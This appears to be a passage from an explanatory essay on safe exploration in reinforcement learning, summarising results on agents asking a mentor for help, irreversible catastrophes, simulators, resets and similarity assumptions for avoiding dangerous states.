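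Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero as the run gets longer, the agent's worst-case regret goes to 1. The mentor could then be certain to survive while the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks the mentor 100 times. It has to guess in at least 99% of the sections and is wrong about half the time. If a wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average, the agent's chance of finishing the run without one is about 1 in 240,000.

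This is a worst case, in which the safe action changes from section to section without any pattern. Plaut and colleagues also proved a positive result for mentors whose behaviour does follow a pattern. Both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero under three conditions:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows in advance.
- That class is simple enough to learn. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. For rules such as "stop if the edge is closer than some distance", it is 1, because no such rule stops at 2 metres but continues at 1. With this measure, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. A stricter measure of simplicity removes that requirement.
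- What the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each of a set of candidate policies and usually follows one with a high weight. It updates the weights by asking the mentor for help at random moments. It also asks the mentor whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

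Even with a mentor and a simple class of policies, the agent still needs some assumption about similarity. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues proved that it cannot do this in general.

### High reward in a world without resets

An agent can survive without achieving anything, and that paper left open whether an agent could survive and also earn a high reward. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can. Their opening example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, resembles the two buildings. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know which is which without further assumptions.

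They measured regret by comparing separate runs of the mentor and the agent from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every later step. That agent would still count as asymptotically optimal, because all actions in Hell are equally good.

With an approach much like the earlier one, the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero, even with infinitely many possible states and no resets. Safety and reward are linked because if the agent's mistakes add only a 1% chance of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would, they reduce its reward by at most about 1% of the total possible.

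The guarantee improves very slowly when the state has many features. Ignoring constant factors, the agent asks the mentor for help on at most a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of T steps, where n is the number of features. After a million steps, this bound is about 3% for one feature and 53% for ten. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues wrote that it is not ready for practical use. They describe the agent as having no prior knowledge, and it doesn't know the environment, but a designer still has to supply the class of policies, the measure of similarity and the mentor.

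### Simulators and resets

Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the Heaven or Hell problem into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, supplying prior knowledge, and allowing outside help. Training in a simulator also relies on outside knowledge, because the simulator is a model that someone built or fitted to data. A robot can fall repeatedly in the simulator without harm, but it learns to avoid the stairwell only if the simulator contains one. If the simulated floor is solid there, ten thousand safe crossings will make the robot more likely to walk into the real stairwell. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that its controlled training did not cover.

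Resets do not remove the need for outside knowledge either, because the robot has already fallen by the time a technician carries it back upstairs. Where a fall does little damage, resets are a good solution because they make complete avoidance unnecessary.

Cohen and colleagues compared this with childhood. For years, parents try to keep their children's surroundings safe enough that most mistakes are recoverable. As they put it, "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." The child can then learn by trial and error, but only because the parents already know which accidents to prevent.

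### Safe starting policies and similar states

The simplest form of outside knowledge is a policy known to be safe, like the cautious policy in SOOPER. It would give the robot a safe route in either of the two buildings. But it would not help the robot decide about the doorway, so a robot with only this policy could stay safe but never improve. To go beyond the policy safely, the robot needs some way to judge an action before trying it.

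Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, called safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts somewhere safe, and "impossible" without prior knowledge of how safety varies. Their method, like the one in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, starts from states known to be safe and judges each new state by its neighbours, assuming that similar states are similarly safe. The agent must also be able to reach the new state and return by a safe path, and it must know in advance where each action will take it. With high probability, it explores everything it can safely reach and never violates the safety constraint. Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on terrain maps for a rover.

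The guarantee depends on the designer's assumption about how fast safety can change. Suppose a rover must keep a safety measure above 0, and the measure is at least 2 where it stands. If the designer assumes that the measure can fall by at most 0.5 per metre, the algorithm will accept states up to 4 metres away. If it can really fall by 1 per metre, the rover could be in danger after 2 metres. The assumption also rules out a sudden drop behind a doorway, so it cannot settle the choice between the two buildings.

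Moldovan and Abbeel supplied the outside knowledge as a prior belief about how the environment works. They considered it critical for safety that the agent can learn about an action before trying it, which usually requires the belief to link different states. For example, a robot that assumes all grey tiles are alike learns something about every grey tile by crossing one, but if it treats the tiles as unrelated, it learns nothing about the next tile however many it has crossed safely. The designer supplies this link, and it will mislead the robot if one grey tile is really a loose cover.

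They also don't think it is enough for the agent to believe that a way back exists. In one of their examples, the agent considers two environments equally likely and could return home in both, but by a different route in each. They regard the trip as unsafe because the agent would not know which route to take.

### Rare accidents and no accidents

Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero. An agent could meet that standard with 1,000 accidents in its first million steps and 10,000 in its first 100 million, as its accident rate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Complete avoidance allows no accidents. Plaut, Zhu and Russell came close to this by requiring the total added chance of a catastrophe, rather than the average, to go to zero.

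Some methods aim only to make accidents rarer. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes PAINT, which replaces the reward in every irreversible state with one lower than any ordinary reward. This encourages the agent to enter such states less often as training goes on, but does not guarantee that it will never enter one.

Outside knowledge does not guarantee complete avoidance either. Moldovan and Abbeel noted that in most environments there is a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system, so their definition of safety does not require certainty.

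The opposite complaint is that safety methods require too much knowledge. Lipton and colleagues wrote that methods relying on experts "may presume an unreasonable level of foreknowledge". They thought it infeasible to confine an agent to policies already known to be safe in reasonably complex environments. Plaut and colleagues' requirements support this complaint, since few designers could supply a perfect measure of similarity. Lipton and colleagues' own method requires only that someone recognise a catastrophe after it happens, yet it reduced deaths in some games.

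This does not contradict the argument from untried actions, because their aim was to stop agents from repeating known mistakes. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the first mistake does. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 cheap robots that share everything they learn, and 20 kinds of hazard that each destroy a robot. If the robots needed only one example of each hazard to learn to avoid it, the warehouse would lose about 20 robots, which may cost less than having experts list every danger in advance. A hospital could not accept this approach for a surgical robot, because the first example of a fatal error would be a patient's death.

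Plaut and colleagues suggested that agents might also learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning, though their model does not cover this. A robot that slips near the stairwell and recovers could learn to stay away from the edge before it ever falls. But it would need some reason to treat the slip as a warning of something worse, and this kind of learning would not protect it from a hazard that gives no warning.
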